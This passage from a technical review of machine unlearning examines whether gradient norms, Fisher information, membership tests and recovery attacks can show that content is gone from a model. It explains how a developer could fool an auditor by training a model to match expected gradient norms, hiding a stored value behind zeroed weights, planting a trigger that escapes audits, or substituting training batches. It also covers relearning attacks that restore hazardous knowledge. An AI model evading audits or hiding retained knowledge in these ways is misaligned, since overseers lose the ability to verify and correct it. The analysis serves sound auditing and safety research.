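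Developers could also let hazardous documents change only a reserved set of weights during training, then delete those weights afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues restricted training in a similar way when they planted private records in chosen weights. Developers would again have to identify the hazardous documents first, because the rest of the model would learn from any they missed.

Filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed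 only about a sixth of the improvement that the uncut version made over K3.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security-related data from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. The new model also builds on K3, so it could still use whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch and mostly tested factual knowledge. Exploiting a software flaw also requires general programming skill, which a model can learn from harmless code. If much of the improvement came from harmless code, even a perfect ranking of the security documents would have missed its main source.

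### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to validate FIL or GNQ on hazardous knowledge. FIL would be hard to test at this scale, for the reasons given earlier. But researchers could test GNQ using the data and models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They could train a smaller model on the unfiltered data, compute GNQ for every document during training, and compare the scores of the documents that the filter removes with those of harmless scientific papers.

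They could then train two more models, one without the highest-scoring removed documents and one without an equal number of removed documents chosen at random. If the knowledge is spread across many documents, both models should do about equally well on WMDP. If the model without the high-scoring documents does much worse, GNQ would have found documents that teach something the others don't. They could test whether GNQ does better on rare details by asking the models separate questions about facts that appear in only one document.

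## What does a change in sensitivity show after unlearning?

Suppose a model outputs the product of two weights, g and w, and has learned the value 5 with g = 1 and w = 5. The developer sets g to 0 to make the model unlearn the value. The model now outputs 0, as does a model with g = 1 and w = 0 that never learned the value. The table compares the three models, using half the squared error as the loss and a Gaussian output with variance 1 for the Fisher matrix.

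| | Learned (g = 1, w = 5) | Silenced (g = 0, w = 5) | Never learned (g = 1, w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on the value 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Gradient for g | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Gradient for w | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Fisher entry for g | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Fisher entry for w | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the silenced model, w still holds 5, and setting g back to 1 restores the output. But the gradient and Fisher entry for w are both zero, so an auditor who checked the sensitivity of w alone might wrongly conclude that this weight no longer has anything to do with the value.

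The total gradient norm can mislead in the other direction, by making the value look unfamiliar after the developer silences the model. The norm rises from 0 to 25, but it is only 5 in a model that never learned the value. The larger norm means the silenced model relearns the value faster, because the square of the norm determines how fast the loss falls when further training begins. With steps of size 0.01, the silenced model gets back to an output of 4.5 in 8 steps, while the model that never learned the value needs about 50.

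So an auditor has to know what the retrained reference would look like, and even then a match proves little. Suppose the output is the product of three weights, h, g and w, and the developer leaves them at 0.2, 0 and 5 after unlearning. The loss is 12.5, the gradient norm is 5 and the trace of the Fisher matrix is 1. A model that never learned the value, with weights 1, 1 and 0, has the same loss, gradient norm and trace. A different weight has the nonzero gradient in each model, but in a large network nobody knows which weights to expect that in.

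A clear mismatch with the reference is better evidence, since it suggests that removal failed or went too far. An auditor would need several retrained models to judge what counts as a mismatch. If retraining is too expensive, similar texts that the model never saw could serve as a rough substitute, provided they match the removed texts in date and topic.

### When a small gradient proves removal

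For some simple models, a gradient norm can form part of a proof that an example has been removed. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradient on the retained data rather than on the removed example. Its models are linear, with a penalty on large weights that makes the total loss strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The gradient on the retained data is therefore zero only at the weights that retraining would produce, and a small gradient means that the model's weights are close to those.

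To get there without retraining, the developer takes one Newton step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* denotes the trained weights, Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient at w*, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss on the retained data. Suppose we add a penalty of 0.125 × w₂² to the earlier model with 100 ordinary examples and an odd one. Training then sets w₂ to 4 instead of 5, and the odd example's gradient there is −1. Without that example, only the penalty depends on w₂, and its second derivative is 0.25. The step is −1/0.25 = −4, which moves w₂ to 0, the same value retraining would give.

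The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step misses slightly and leaves some gradient on the retained data, the gradient residual. Guo and colleagues prove that its norm is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C is the maximum length of an example's gradient, γ limits how quickly the curvature can change, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of training examples. They also derive a bound from the actual data, which was several orders of magnitude smaller in their tests.

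If an inexact method left a small residual, such as w₂ = 0.001, the predictions would hardly change, but anyone who knew that retraining gives exactly 0 could tell that the odd example had been in the data. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues add a random term bᵀw to the loss during the original training. A model with a residual of u is then the same model that retraining would have produced if the noise had been b − u instead of b. If the two noise values are about equally likely, nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer removed the example or retrained without it.

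The resulting guarantee has the same form as differential privacy, with an ε and a small failure probability δ, but it compares the model after removal with a retrained model. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the noise must be about 4.4 times the bound on the residual. The bounds add up over successive deletions, and once their sum is too large for the noise to mask, the developer has to retrain.

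In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to recognize ten kinds of scene in a million photographs, using features from a network that they left unchanged. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, the hardest digits to remove, those that required the largest Newton steps, were oddly shaped outliers.

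### Why the proof needs convexity and a known training process

Without the penalty, fitting the odd example's label sets w₂ to 5. The gradients of the 100 ordinary examples cancel, and none affects w₂, so the gradient on the retained data is zero even before unlearning. The model therefore passes the test while it still holds the memorized label. With the penalty, w₂ is 4 and the retained gradient is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which correctly shows that the model differs from the reference.

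A large network that closely fits its training data resembles the version without the penalty. Many settings of its weights give almost no gradient on the retain set, and these may include the weights of the original model, with everything it has memorized.

The guarantee also depends on facts about training that can't be determined from the finished weights. The developer must have added the noise before the deletion request arrives, and an auditor has to know the size of the noise, the regularization penalty and the retained data. In the photograph experiment, the certificate covers only the final linear classifiers. That is enough if the feature network wasn't trained on the private data. Otherwise, the developer must train that network with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues state that their method doesn't support non-convex losses.

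Later work has made Newton steps more accurate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies logistic regression in which the number of parameters grows with the number of examples. Increasing both a hundredfold should make the error about 10 times smaller after one step and about 1,000 times smaller after two. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) bounds the error for repeated deletions. If a developer removes 10 of 10,000 examples, the bound is on the order of one millionth after one step and one trillionth after two, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the proof still requires enough curvature around the solution, which large networks lack in many directions.

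Certificates based on Newton steps also weaken if training stops before the minimum. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, avoid this by following the actual training run. At each step, they record the example's gradient norm, which shows how far the example moved the weights. Its total pull is

Σₖ c^(steps remaining after k) × η‖∇ℓ(θₖ; z)‖

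where η is the step size, θₖ stands for the weights at step k and z is the example. The number c, which is at most 1, limits how far apart two models can be after a training step, as a fraction of their distance before it. With c = 0.99, a pull from 500 steps before the end counts for less than 1% of its original size.

To delete the example, the developer trains the model for a few more steps on the remaining data and adds noise in proportion to this total. The resulting model is provably hard to distinguish from one that never saw the example and went through the same extra steps. During training, the developer only has to store one number per example. On features from a fixed image network, the noise required for the same guarantee varied by about a factor of ten between examples.

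A record of gradient norms can therefore support a proof that a single measurement after unlearning cannot. But the proof requires c ≤ 1, which convexity ensures. In a deep network, a training step can push two nearby models further apart, so a small early effect from one example may grow instead of fading. Benarroch and colleagues prove their certificate for ordinary, noiseless training only when the loss is smooth and convex, and for noisy training only in a form of linear regression.

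Adding noise can partly replace convexity as a basis for unlearning guarantees. Langevin unlearning, which Chien and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds noise during both training and unlearning and comes with guarantees for non-convex models. Roughly, with enough noisy steps on the retained data, the weights depend less on where they started, including on anything the original training put there. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) write in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* that getting such guarantees for neural networks has so far meant accepting higher error. None of these guarantees covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, without added noise.

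### Predicting how long unlearning will take

Sepahvand and colleagues improve the analysis of Langevin unlearning by giving each example its own privacy loss. They calculate it from the example's gradient norms during training, as in the per-example privacy accounting described earlier. According to their theory, the number of unlearning steps needed grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so doubling a large privacy loss adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

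They tested this mainly on ResNet-18, a network that classifies small images. They estimated the privacy losses from 35 checkpoints of one training run and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, ranging from low to high privacy loss. To unlearn a set, they continued training on the other images. They then measured how long the model took to come within 5% of one retrained without the set, on measures such as accuracy and a simple membership test. Sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn. This was also true when they trained and unlearned without noise, although the theory doesn't cover that case.

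The average gradient norm over all of training was the best low-compute substitute for the privacy loss. Even the norm at the end of training correlated well with the privacy loss on these networks. Dorseuil and colleagues got a less favourable result for the final gradient norm when they looked for exposed examples, but the two experiments used different models and targets.

The privacy losses also predicted the loss barrier between the original model and the retrained one. This barrier is the largest amount by which the loss, along a straight line between the two sets of weights, exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends. Before unlearning, the barrier was higher for forget sets with higher privacy losses. After unlearning, it was about as low as the barrier between two independently retrained models.

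The privacy loss comes from the original training run, so it is the same whether the developer then unlearns for a thousand steps or does nothing. It therefore can't show whether unlearning worked, which Sepahvand and colleagues tested by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. A developer can still use the privacy loss to decide how long to continue unlearning, and an auditor could use it to choose hard cases.

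The loss barrier does describe the model after unlearning, but a low barrier doesn't prove that the value is gone either. On the straight line from the silenced model (g = 0, w = 5) to the one that never learned the value (g = 1, w = 0), the loss on the value 5 never exceeds 12.5, the loss at both ends. It falls to about 7 at the midpoint, where g has risen to 0.5 and w is still 2.5. The barrier is therefore zero, even though the silenced model still contains the value.

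The theory also covers only one example at a time. Sepahvand and colleagues tried an existing bound for groups, but it was too loose to separate easy forget sets from hard ones, so they used the average privacy loss of each set. An average of individual scores could underestimate the combined effect of many documents that contain the same information.

### Does Fisher information follow recovery?

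Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured Fisher information in language models before unlearning, after it, and again after relearning, which here means a brief period of further training. They compared six methods:

- three versions of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set
- two versions of negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to treat the forget texts as rejected answers
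- one method that trains on random labels

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The table shows their results from applying plain gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, for 100 successive removal requests. For relearning, they trained the model on the forget texts themselves. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

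| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low in all three runs, so it was of little use for predicting which models would recover. The Fisher measurements roughly tracked recovery. After a single removal request, the distribution of Fisher values across the weights shifted slightly and then returned to its original position. After many requests, it shifted towards lower values. Relearning reversed this shift with moderate settings, but the shift was permanent in the run with the highest learning rate.

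This evidence for the Fisher measure is weaker than it may seem, partly because much of the agreement appears only after relearning, when the auditor already knows whether the content came back. Xu and colleagues report that a more concentrated distribution before relearning indicates that forgetting is reversible, but they show the distributions only as plots and give no cut-off. The shift also looked similar on the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text, and the model that couldn't recover was also useless for everything else. The shift therefore seems to reflect how badly unlearning damaged the whole model, not whether particular content is gone.

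They used the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradients for the labels in the data. In the example with g and w, silencing the model raises its entry for g from 0 to 625, because the model's error grows while g still has a strong effect on the output. So if the values fall after a model gets worse, many weights have probably lost their effect on the output. This could be damage or deletion, and the Fisher values alone don't distinguish the two.

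The mean PCA distance was more useful as an early warning. It measures how far a model's average internal activation moves along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. In the Yi-6B runs, it was about 10 to 12 in the two models that recovered and more than 100 in the one that didn't. But the scale doesn't carry over to other models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77% accuracy on the forget set from a distance of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near zero after reaching a distance of 34. Even within that Llama model, accuracy returned to 77% from a distance of 2.6 after gradient ascent, but only to 44% from a smaller distance, 1.3, after NPO.

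Recovery is also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues compare the relearned models with the original model, not with a retrained reference. The forget set in the Yi-6B experiments consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. A model that had never seen those texts would still predict many of their tokens, and it would improve if trained on them. Restored accuracy shows that the damage was reversible, but some of the improvement may come from new learning or a general repair of the model rather than the return of memorized text.

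The speed of recovery is more informative. In another run, unlearning had reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero. Retraining the model on a tenth of that set raised its accuracy to 67%, while the same amount of retained or unrelated text left it below 0.1%. Ten times as much unrelated text, however, restored it to 66%.

Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of forgetting that was both lasting and limited to its target. They combined gradient ascent with WAGLE, which selects weights by their importance for unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The relearning used only unrelated text, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone retrained the model on part of the forget set. The researchers call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible"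 and conclude that no single metric is enough to certify durable removal.

### Making the forget set hard to relearn

If a steep loss around the unlearned model makes relearning fast, a developer could try to flatten it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small shift δ in the weights. Their method makes the forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the content, stay low even after the most harmful shift of length ρ or less. To a first approximation, this means minimizing

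forget loss + ρ × (norm of the forget loss's gradient)

The method is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), after an existing technique for training models that generalize better. The paper also tests penalizing the gradient norm directly. The table shows results for NPO on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

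| Forget texts used for relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% | 39% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% | 56% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% | 57% |

After relearning on 60 texts, plain NPO nearly returned to the original model's accuracy. SAM slowed recovery considerably but didn't stop it. Before relearning, all three models were close to guessing, so exam accuracy alone was not enough to tell them apart. The direct penalty on the gradient norm gave less protection after 20 texts than any of the other four smoothing methods Fan and colleagues tested. A smaller norm at the unlearned weights limits how fast relearning starts, but it doesn't limit what happens once the weights have moved.

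Slowing an attacker down is useful, especially if the attacker has few relevant texts. But because the developer has trained the model to have a small gradient on the forget set, a small gradient there now mainly shows auditors that the optimization worked. It was already ambiguous evidence before such training.

In an extreme case of the three-weight product, h and g are both 0 and w is 5, so every gradient is zero, and so is the whole Fisher matrix. A gradient penalty would already be at its minimum. Gradient descent from exactly that point would never change the weights, so a relearning test would not reveal the stored value either. Yet w is still 5, and opening both gates, h and g, restores the output immediately. Random noise would normally push a real model off such a point, but a nearly flat region could still delay relearning long enough for the model to pass a short test.

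Flatness training could also make the Fisher measurements that Xu and colleagues used misleading. For a single text, the empirical Fisher values add up to the squared gradient norm. Penalizing that norm would therefore lower the Fisher values, and Xu and colleagues also saw them fall in models that could not recover. An auditor who treated low Fisher values as a sign of lasting removal might then approve a model that relearns the content after training on at most 60 texts.

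The link between the penalty and the Fisher values is weaker for NPO. Apart from its sign, the gradient of NPO's forget loss is the text's ordinary gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model gives the text less probability, so the penalty can fall even if the ordinary gradient stays large. An auditor would need to know which loss the developer flattened and compute the gradient of the ordinary loss separately.

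An auditor would detect the model with two closed gates by comparing it with a retrained reference, since its gradient norm is 0 and the reference's is 5. But a developer who knew the reference value could train the model to match it, for example by setting h to 0.2. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the measure after the developer has finished unlearning, and by computing it on paraphrases and related texts that the developer didn't have.

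## What other tests does a claim of removal need?

Since a developer can train a model to have the gradient norm an auditor expects, the auditor also has to try to recover the content. Prompting can refute the claim that a model no longer gives out a phone number, while a recovery attack on the weights can refute the stronger claim that the model no longer stores it. Failing to recover the number with these tests doesn't prove either claim.

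### Questions and membership tests

The easiest test is to ask the model about the removed content. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that unlearning methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that such questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. But a model that still has the knowledge may fail to answer because something suppresses the answer or because the auditor used the wrong prompt.

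*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) describes a model with more than a billion parameters that reproduced a planted text word for word after one special prompt, although the usual audits found nothing. A loss-based test measures how well a model predicts a text after that text's own opening words, so it misses a copy that appears only after an unrelated trigger. Building such a model requires control of the training run and, in this experiment, of how the model is served, so the risk arises mainly when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer.

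A membership test can also succeed where extraction fails, as in the earlier example of a phone number whose digits became twice as likely. Che and colleagues prove that neither kind of exposure limits the other, so an unlearning method can remove one and leave the other unchanged.

Membership tests of unlearned models usually compare the removed records with records the model never saw. Researchers often treat an AUC near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting, because it means the test can't distinguish the two groups. Gulati and Wunder (2026) examined this interpretation in *Deletion You Can Check*, using two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A sound test should give an AUC near 0.5 for those 200 records in the retrained models. The actual AUC was 0.47 on scientific abstracts, but 0.12 and 0.26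 on book excerpts, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that retraining had failed to remove the excerpts.

The unseen excerpts came from different books, and the test had probably detected that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen excerpts from the same pool, one model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

An AUC near 0.5 can be just as misleading. In one series of runs on the abstracts, four of seven gradient-ascent settings had an average AUC in the acceptable range, but perplexity on the retained records rose at least twelvefold. The removed records were no longer detectable because unlearning had damaged the model.

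Gulati and Wunder therefore also measure how far unlearning moves the loss on the removed records towards its value after retraining:

(loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

The tests require a value of at least 0.5 for the removed records and a change of at most 0.2 on the same scale for the retained ones. The model must also have an AUC near 0.5 and lose little quality. On the abstracts, the retrained Llama model passed in all three runs, but none of the tested settings of three unlearning methods did. A small shift is weak evidence of removal, because an ordinary update on 200 new records, which deleted nothing, gave values of 0.06 to 0.13.

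### Getting removed content back

For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a social insurance number and a Canadian postcode. They trained a language model to memorize these details and then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one form of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes by examining the probabilities behind the output. This format allows more than 17 million codes, so guessing can't explain the result. Recovering a blood type would be much weaker evidence, since there are only eight.

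The recovery relied on a trace that unlearning had left. Training a model to assign less probability to a correct answer can make that answer conspicuously unlikely. A model that had never been trained on the postcode wouldn't be expected to treat its characters differently from others.

A failed recovery attempt can also give false reassurance. In earlier research, storing a model's weights at lower precision brought back forgotten facts, but Hu and colleagues recovered few private details that way. An auditor who tried only this method might have approved a model that still contained the postcodes.

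In a relearning test, a model trained on the removed text may simply learn it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing the model on others that cannot be guessed from them. If the model answers correctly, the information must still have been in its weights. For facts learned during pretraining, this training recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

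This design is hard to apply to a single deletion request because there may be no other removed facts to train on. Passing the test also doesn't prove removal, as the three-weight example showed.

Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning may look more robust when researchers test it on information taught through extra fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues and Gulati and Wunder both tested records learned through fine-tuning, so records learned during pretraining could be harder to remove than those experiments suggest.

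### Information that never reaches the output

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look for traces in a model's internal activations. They train two simple classifiers to predict whether a text was in the forget set, one from the original model's activations and the other from the unlearned model's, and push the two to make the same predictions. Anything the classifiers can still predict under this constraint comes from information that both models share, which they call residual knowledge. Information found only in the original model counts as unlearned. The table gives their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about fictional authors.

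| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | not reported | 0.002 | – |

The result for retraining is a useful control because, if the classifiers had only detected a difference in topic, they should have detected it in the retrained model too. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attacks that reverse unlearning more strongly than a recent membership test did.

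The exact amounts are less reliable. By definition, unlearned and residual information add up to the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same for every method that starts from the same model. In the table, the sum ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Small differences between methods may therefore mean little, although the gap between gradient ascent and retraining is larger than this spread.

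The estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound. A high value is good evidence that information remains, but a low value may only mean that simple classifiers on the last layer didn't detect it. RMU disrupts internal representations, so its low score may partly reflect a change in the activations the classifiers use. Even a high value shows only that the model's activations distinguish the removed texts from others. A classifier might recognize a patient's letter without revealing the diagnosis.

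### Records that an average hides

Suppose a developer removes 1,000 records, and a membership test can't distinguish 990 of them from unseen records but always detects the other ten. The overall AUC is 0.505, which looks like success even though ten people's records are still detectable.

The people behind those ten records may not be a random selection. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied emails from the energy company Enron that contain phone numbers. The Houston area code occurs 135,307 times in the dataset, and the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, occurs once, so a forget set chosen at random will almost never include the Allentown number. The researchers use "minority" to mean any group of records that share a rare value, whether or not the value is demographic.

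They compared unlearning on randomly chosen emails with unlearning on copies of the same emails that had the rarest area code. They measured leakage relative to the retrained reference:

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

For GPT-2 after gradient ascent, leakage on a loss-based test was 0.089 for the random emails and 0.140, or 57% higher, for those altered to contain a rare area code. Across the experiments, leakage was at least 20% higher for rare values in most cases. One exception was gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B, where the scores were −0.562 for the random emails and −0.430 for the altered ones. Negative scores mean that gradient ascent made the emails look less familiar to the model than retraining would have, and this effect was weaker for the emails with the rare area code.

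Much of the difference existed before unlearning: the original GPT-2 model leaked 49% more about the emails with the rare code, probably because it had memorized them more strongly. All the altered emails also shared one code, which the model could learn from about a hundred emails, so the effect on one person's record could be different.

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, found that removing unusual examples takes more steps of gradient ascent but does little damage to the model's other output, whereas removing ordinary examples quickly makes that output worse. Wei and colleagues gave every method the same small amount of compute, so some of the extra leakage might disappear if developers continued unlearning for longer.

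An auditor can avoid averages by testing each record separately. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes a version of the LiRA attack that does this. The attack checks whether the audited model's behavior on a record is more like that of models that learned and then unlearned the record, or that of models that never saw it. Estimating both behaviors requires many reference models, so an auditor can rarely run the attack on every record.

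An auditor could use parameter sensitivity to decide which records get the most demanding tests, reserving them for records with high privacy losses or gradient norms during training. Sepahvand and colleagues found that images with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn. If the developer has only the final model and its training data, the auditor could use the Newton-step estimate instead. The auditor should also test a random sample and any known duplicates, because these scores can miss content that many documents share.

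Sensitivity seems less useful for judging the result of a removal. Gulati and Wunder compared models before and after exact retraining to try to identify which records had been deleted. The change in a record's loss identified them with an AUC above 0.99, as did comparing the direction of the record's gradient with the direction in which the weights had moved. The change in gradient norm did worse and took about three times as long to compute as the change in loss.

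### The same weights with and without a record

Even perfect tests of the finished model could not always show whether a developer had deleted the requested examples. In the original two-weight model, the 100 ordinary labels are half 0 and half 2, so w₁ is 1. If two people ask the developer to delete one example labelled 0 and one labelled 2, the mean of the remaining 98 labels is still 1, so retraining without those examples would give exactly the same weights as doing nothing.

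Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that something similar can happen in neural networks. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average gradient. A developer can therefore replace every batch that contains a deleted example with one that doesn't, and claim that the substitute batches produced the existing model.

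This also undermines training logs as evidence. A log can record the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. The auditor has to allow for small differences because computers round numbers differently. For standard models and datasets, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that reproduce the recorded weights within such tolerances. They conclude that comparing weights can't prove unlearning, and that an auditor has to check which procedure the developer ran.

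Tests of the weights can still refute a developer's claim that content is gone, although they can't prove that the developer never used it. In the two-weight model, no selection of the ordinary examples could produce w₂ = 5. Similarly, a developer can't use a training log to explain away a random phone number that the model still completes.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also argues that definitions based on retraining generally can't be audited. It proposes testing the model's outputs for a form of statistical independence instead. Such a test could check a claim about the model's current behaviour, but it wouldn't reveal which data the developer used.

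### Auditing the procedure

An auditor can test an unlearning method by applying it many times to data with a known history. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, randomly choose about half of a set of candidate examples, train a model on them together with the retained data, and then unlearn them. The model never sees the other half. An auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which candidates it was trained on. If the method works well, the guesses should be right only about half the time.

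The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε, which limits how different an unlearned model can be from a retrained one. The table shows the bounds for a small image classifier. The forget set was either a random selection of images or came mostly from separate classes.

| Unlearning method | Bound on ε, random images | Bound on ε, separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update | 142.5 | 10 |
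| Further training on retained images | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 86 |

The Newton-style update has a formal guarantee for convex losses, but the network's loss isn't convex. The update's bound on randomly chosen images was the highest of all, so the guarantee didn't hold for the network. The much lower bound for separate classes shows that the choice of forget set can strongly affect the result.

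Two methods with proofs that apply to neural networks passed the audit, but passing is weaker evidence than failing. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even when the developer allowed an ε of 100,000, a guarantee too weak to rule anything out. The method may work better than its proof shows, or the audit may miss remaining traces of the deleted data. Gradient ascent also had a bound of only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text, despite doing badly on images. Since the audit requires dozens of training runs, it is better suited to checking a method on small models than to checking a single deletion from a large model.

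Another approach builds evidence of deletion into the model. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) measure the gap between how likely an answer is under the original model and how likely it is under the unlearned model. They call a deletion auditable if this gap separates the removed records from the retained ones. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested was auditable while also forgetting well, performing well on retained data and resisting membership tests. They therefore train the model further when necessary to widen the gap.

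The wider gap shows that the developer changed the model's response to the removed records, but it doesn't show that the change matches retraining. The training target is an average gap of 6 per token, equivalent to dividing each token's probability by about 400. Suppose a model gives each digit of a memorized phone number a probability of 1. Retraining would lower this to about 0.1, a gap of only 2.3, while a gap of 6 would lower it to 0.0025. The correct digits would then be unusually unlikely, like the postcodes that Hu and colleagues recovered.

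In Tiwary and colleagues' proposed system, the original model also continues to write the draft answers. The system rejects drafts with a large gap and tries again. This may stop users from seeing the removed content, but the company still has to keep the original weights, and everything they contain, in service.

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence that a developer ran a particular program. Tang and colleagues describe systems that perform unlearning on protected hardware or produce a mathematical proof of correct execution. Such evidence guards against a dishonest developer, but not against a poor unlearning method. A valid proof that a developer ran gradient ascent, for example, would not make the postcodes any harder to recover.

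### How an audit can expose other people

An auditor who questions a model about a deleted record may also learn about records that remain. Tang and colleagues prove this for convex models, assuming that the auditor sees only the model's slightly noisy predictions and that the developer may have carried out only part of the unlearning. For any question the auditor asks, they show that

|effect of a retained record| ≥ κ × |effect of incomplete unlearning| − remainder

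Each effect is a change in the model's prediction, and κ is a scaling factor. The remainder is zero if the gradients of the retained and deleted records, weighted by H⁻¹, lie along the same line. A question that reveals incomplete unlearning then also reveals whether the retained record was in the training data.

In the two-weight model, deleting one example labelled 2 changes w₁ by about 0.01. An auditor who can measure w₁ precisely enough to detect this can also tell whether any other example with that label was in the training data. Checking the odd example is safer for everyone else, because its prediction depends only on w₂, which no ordinary example affects. Tang and colleagues also found the conflict between auditing and privacy in experiments with non-convex models.

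Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that querying the models from before and after unlearning reveals more about which retained records were in the training data than querying either model alone. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) proposes checking the privacy of retained records as well as removed ones, and finds that most existing methods don't protect records well enough.

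In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report that unlearning leaves detectable traces in both a model's output and its internal representations. An outsider who finds these traces may learn that a company removed something, and sometimes what it was. Giving an authorized auditor the model from before and after unlearning is therefore safer than publishing both versions.

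### What data-protection law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. As Gulati and Wunder point out, it doesn't define how to test a trained model for the remaining influence of that data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a related test for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

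This standard concerns what people can obtain from a model, not whether the model matches a retrained reference, so even a retrained model could fail it. Under this standard, testing with ordinary prompts would not be enough if a company publishes the weights, because anyone could then try recovery attacks and further training.
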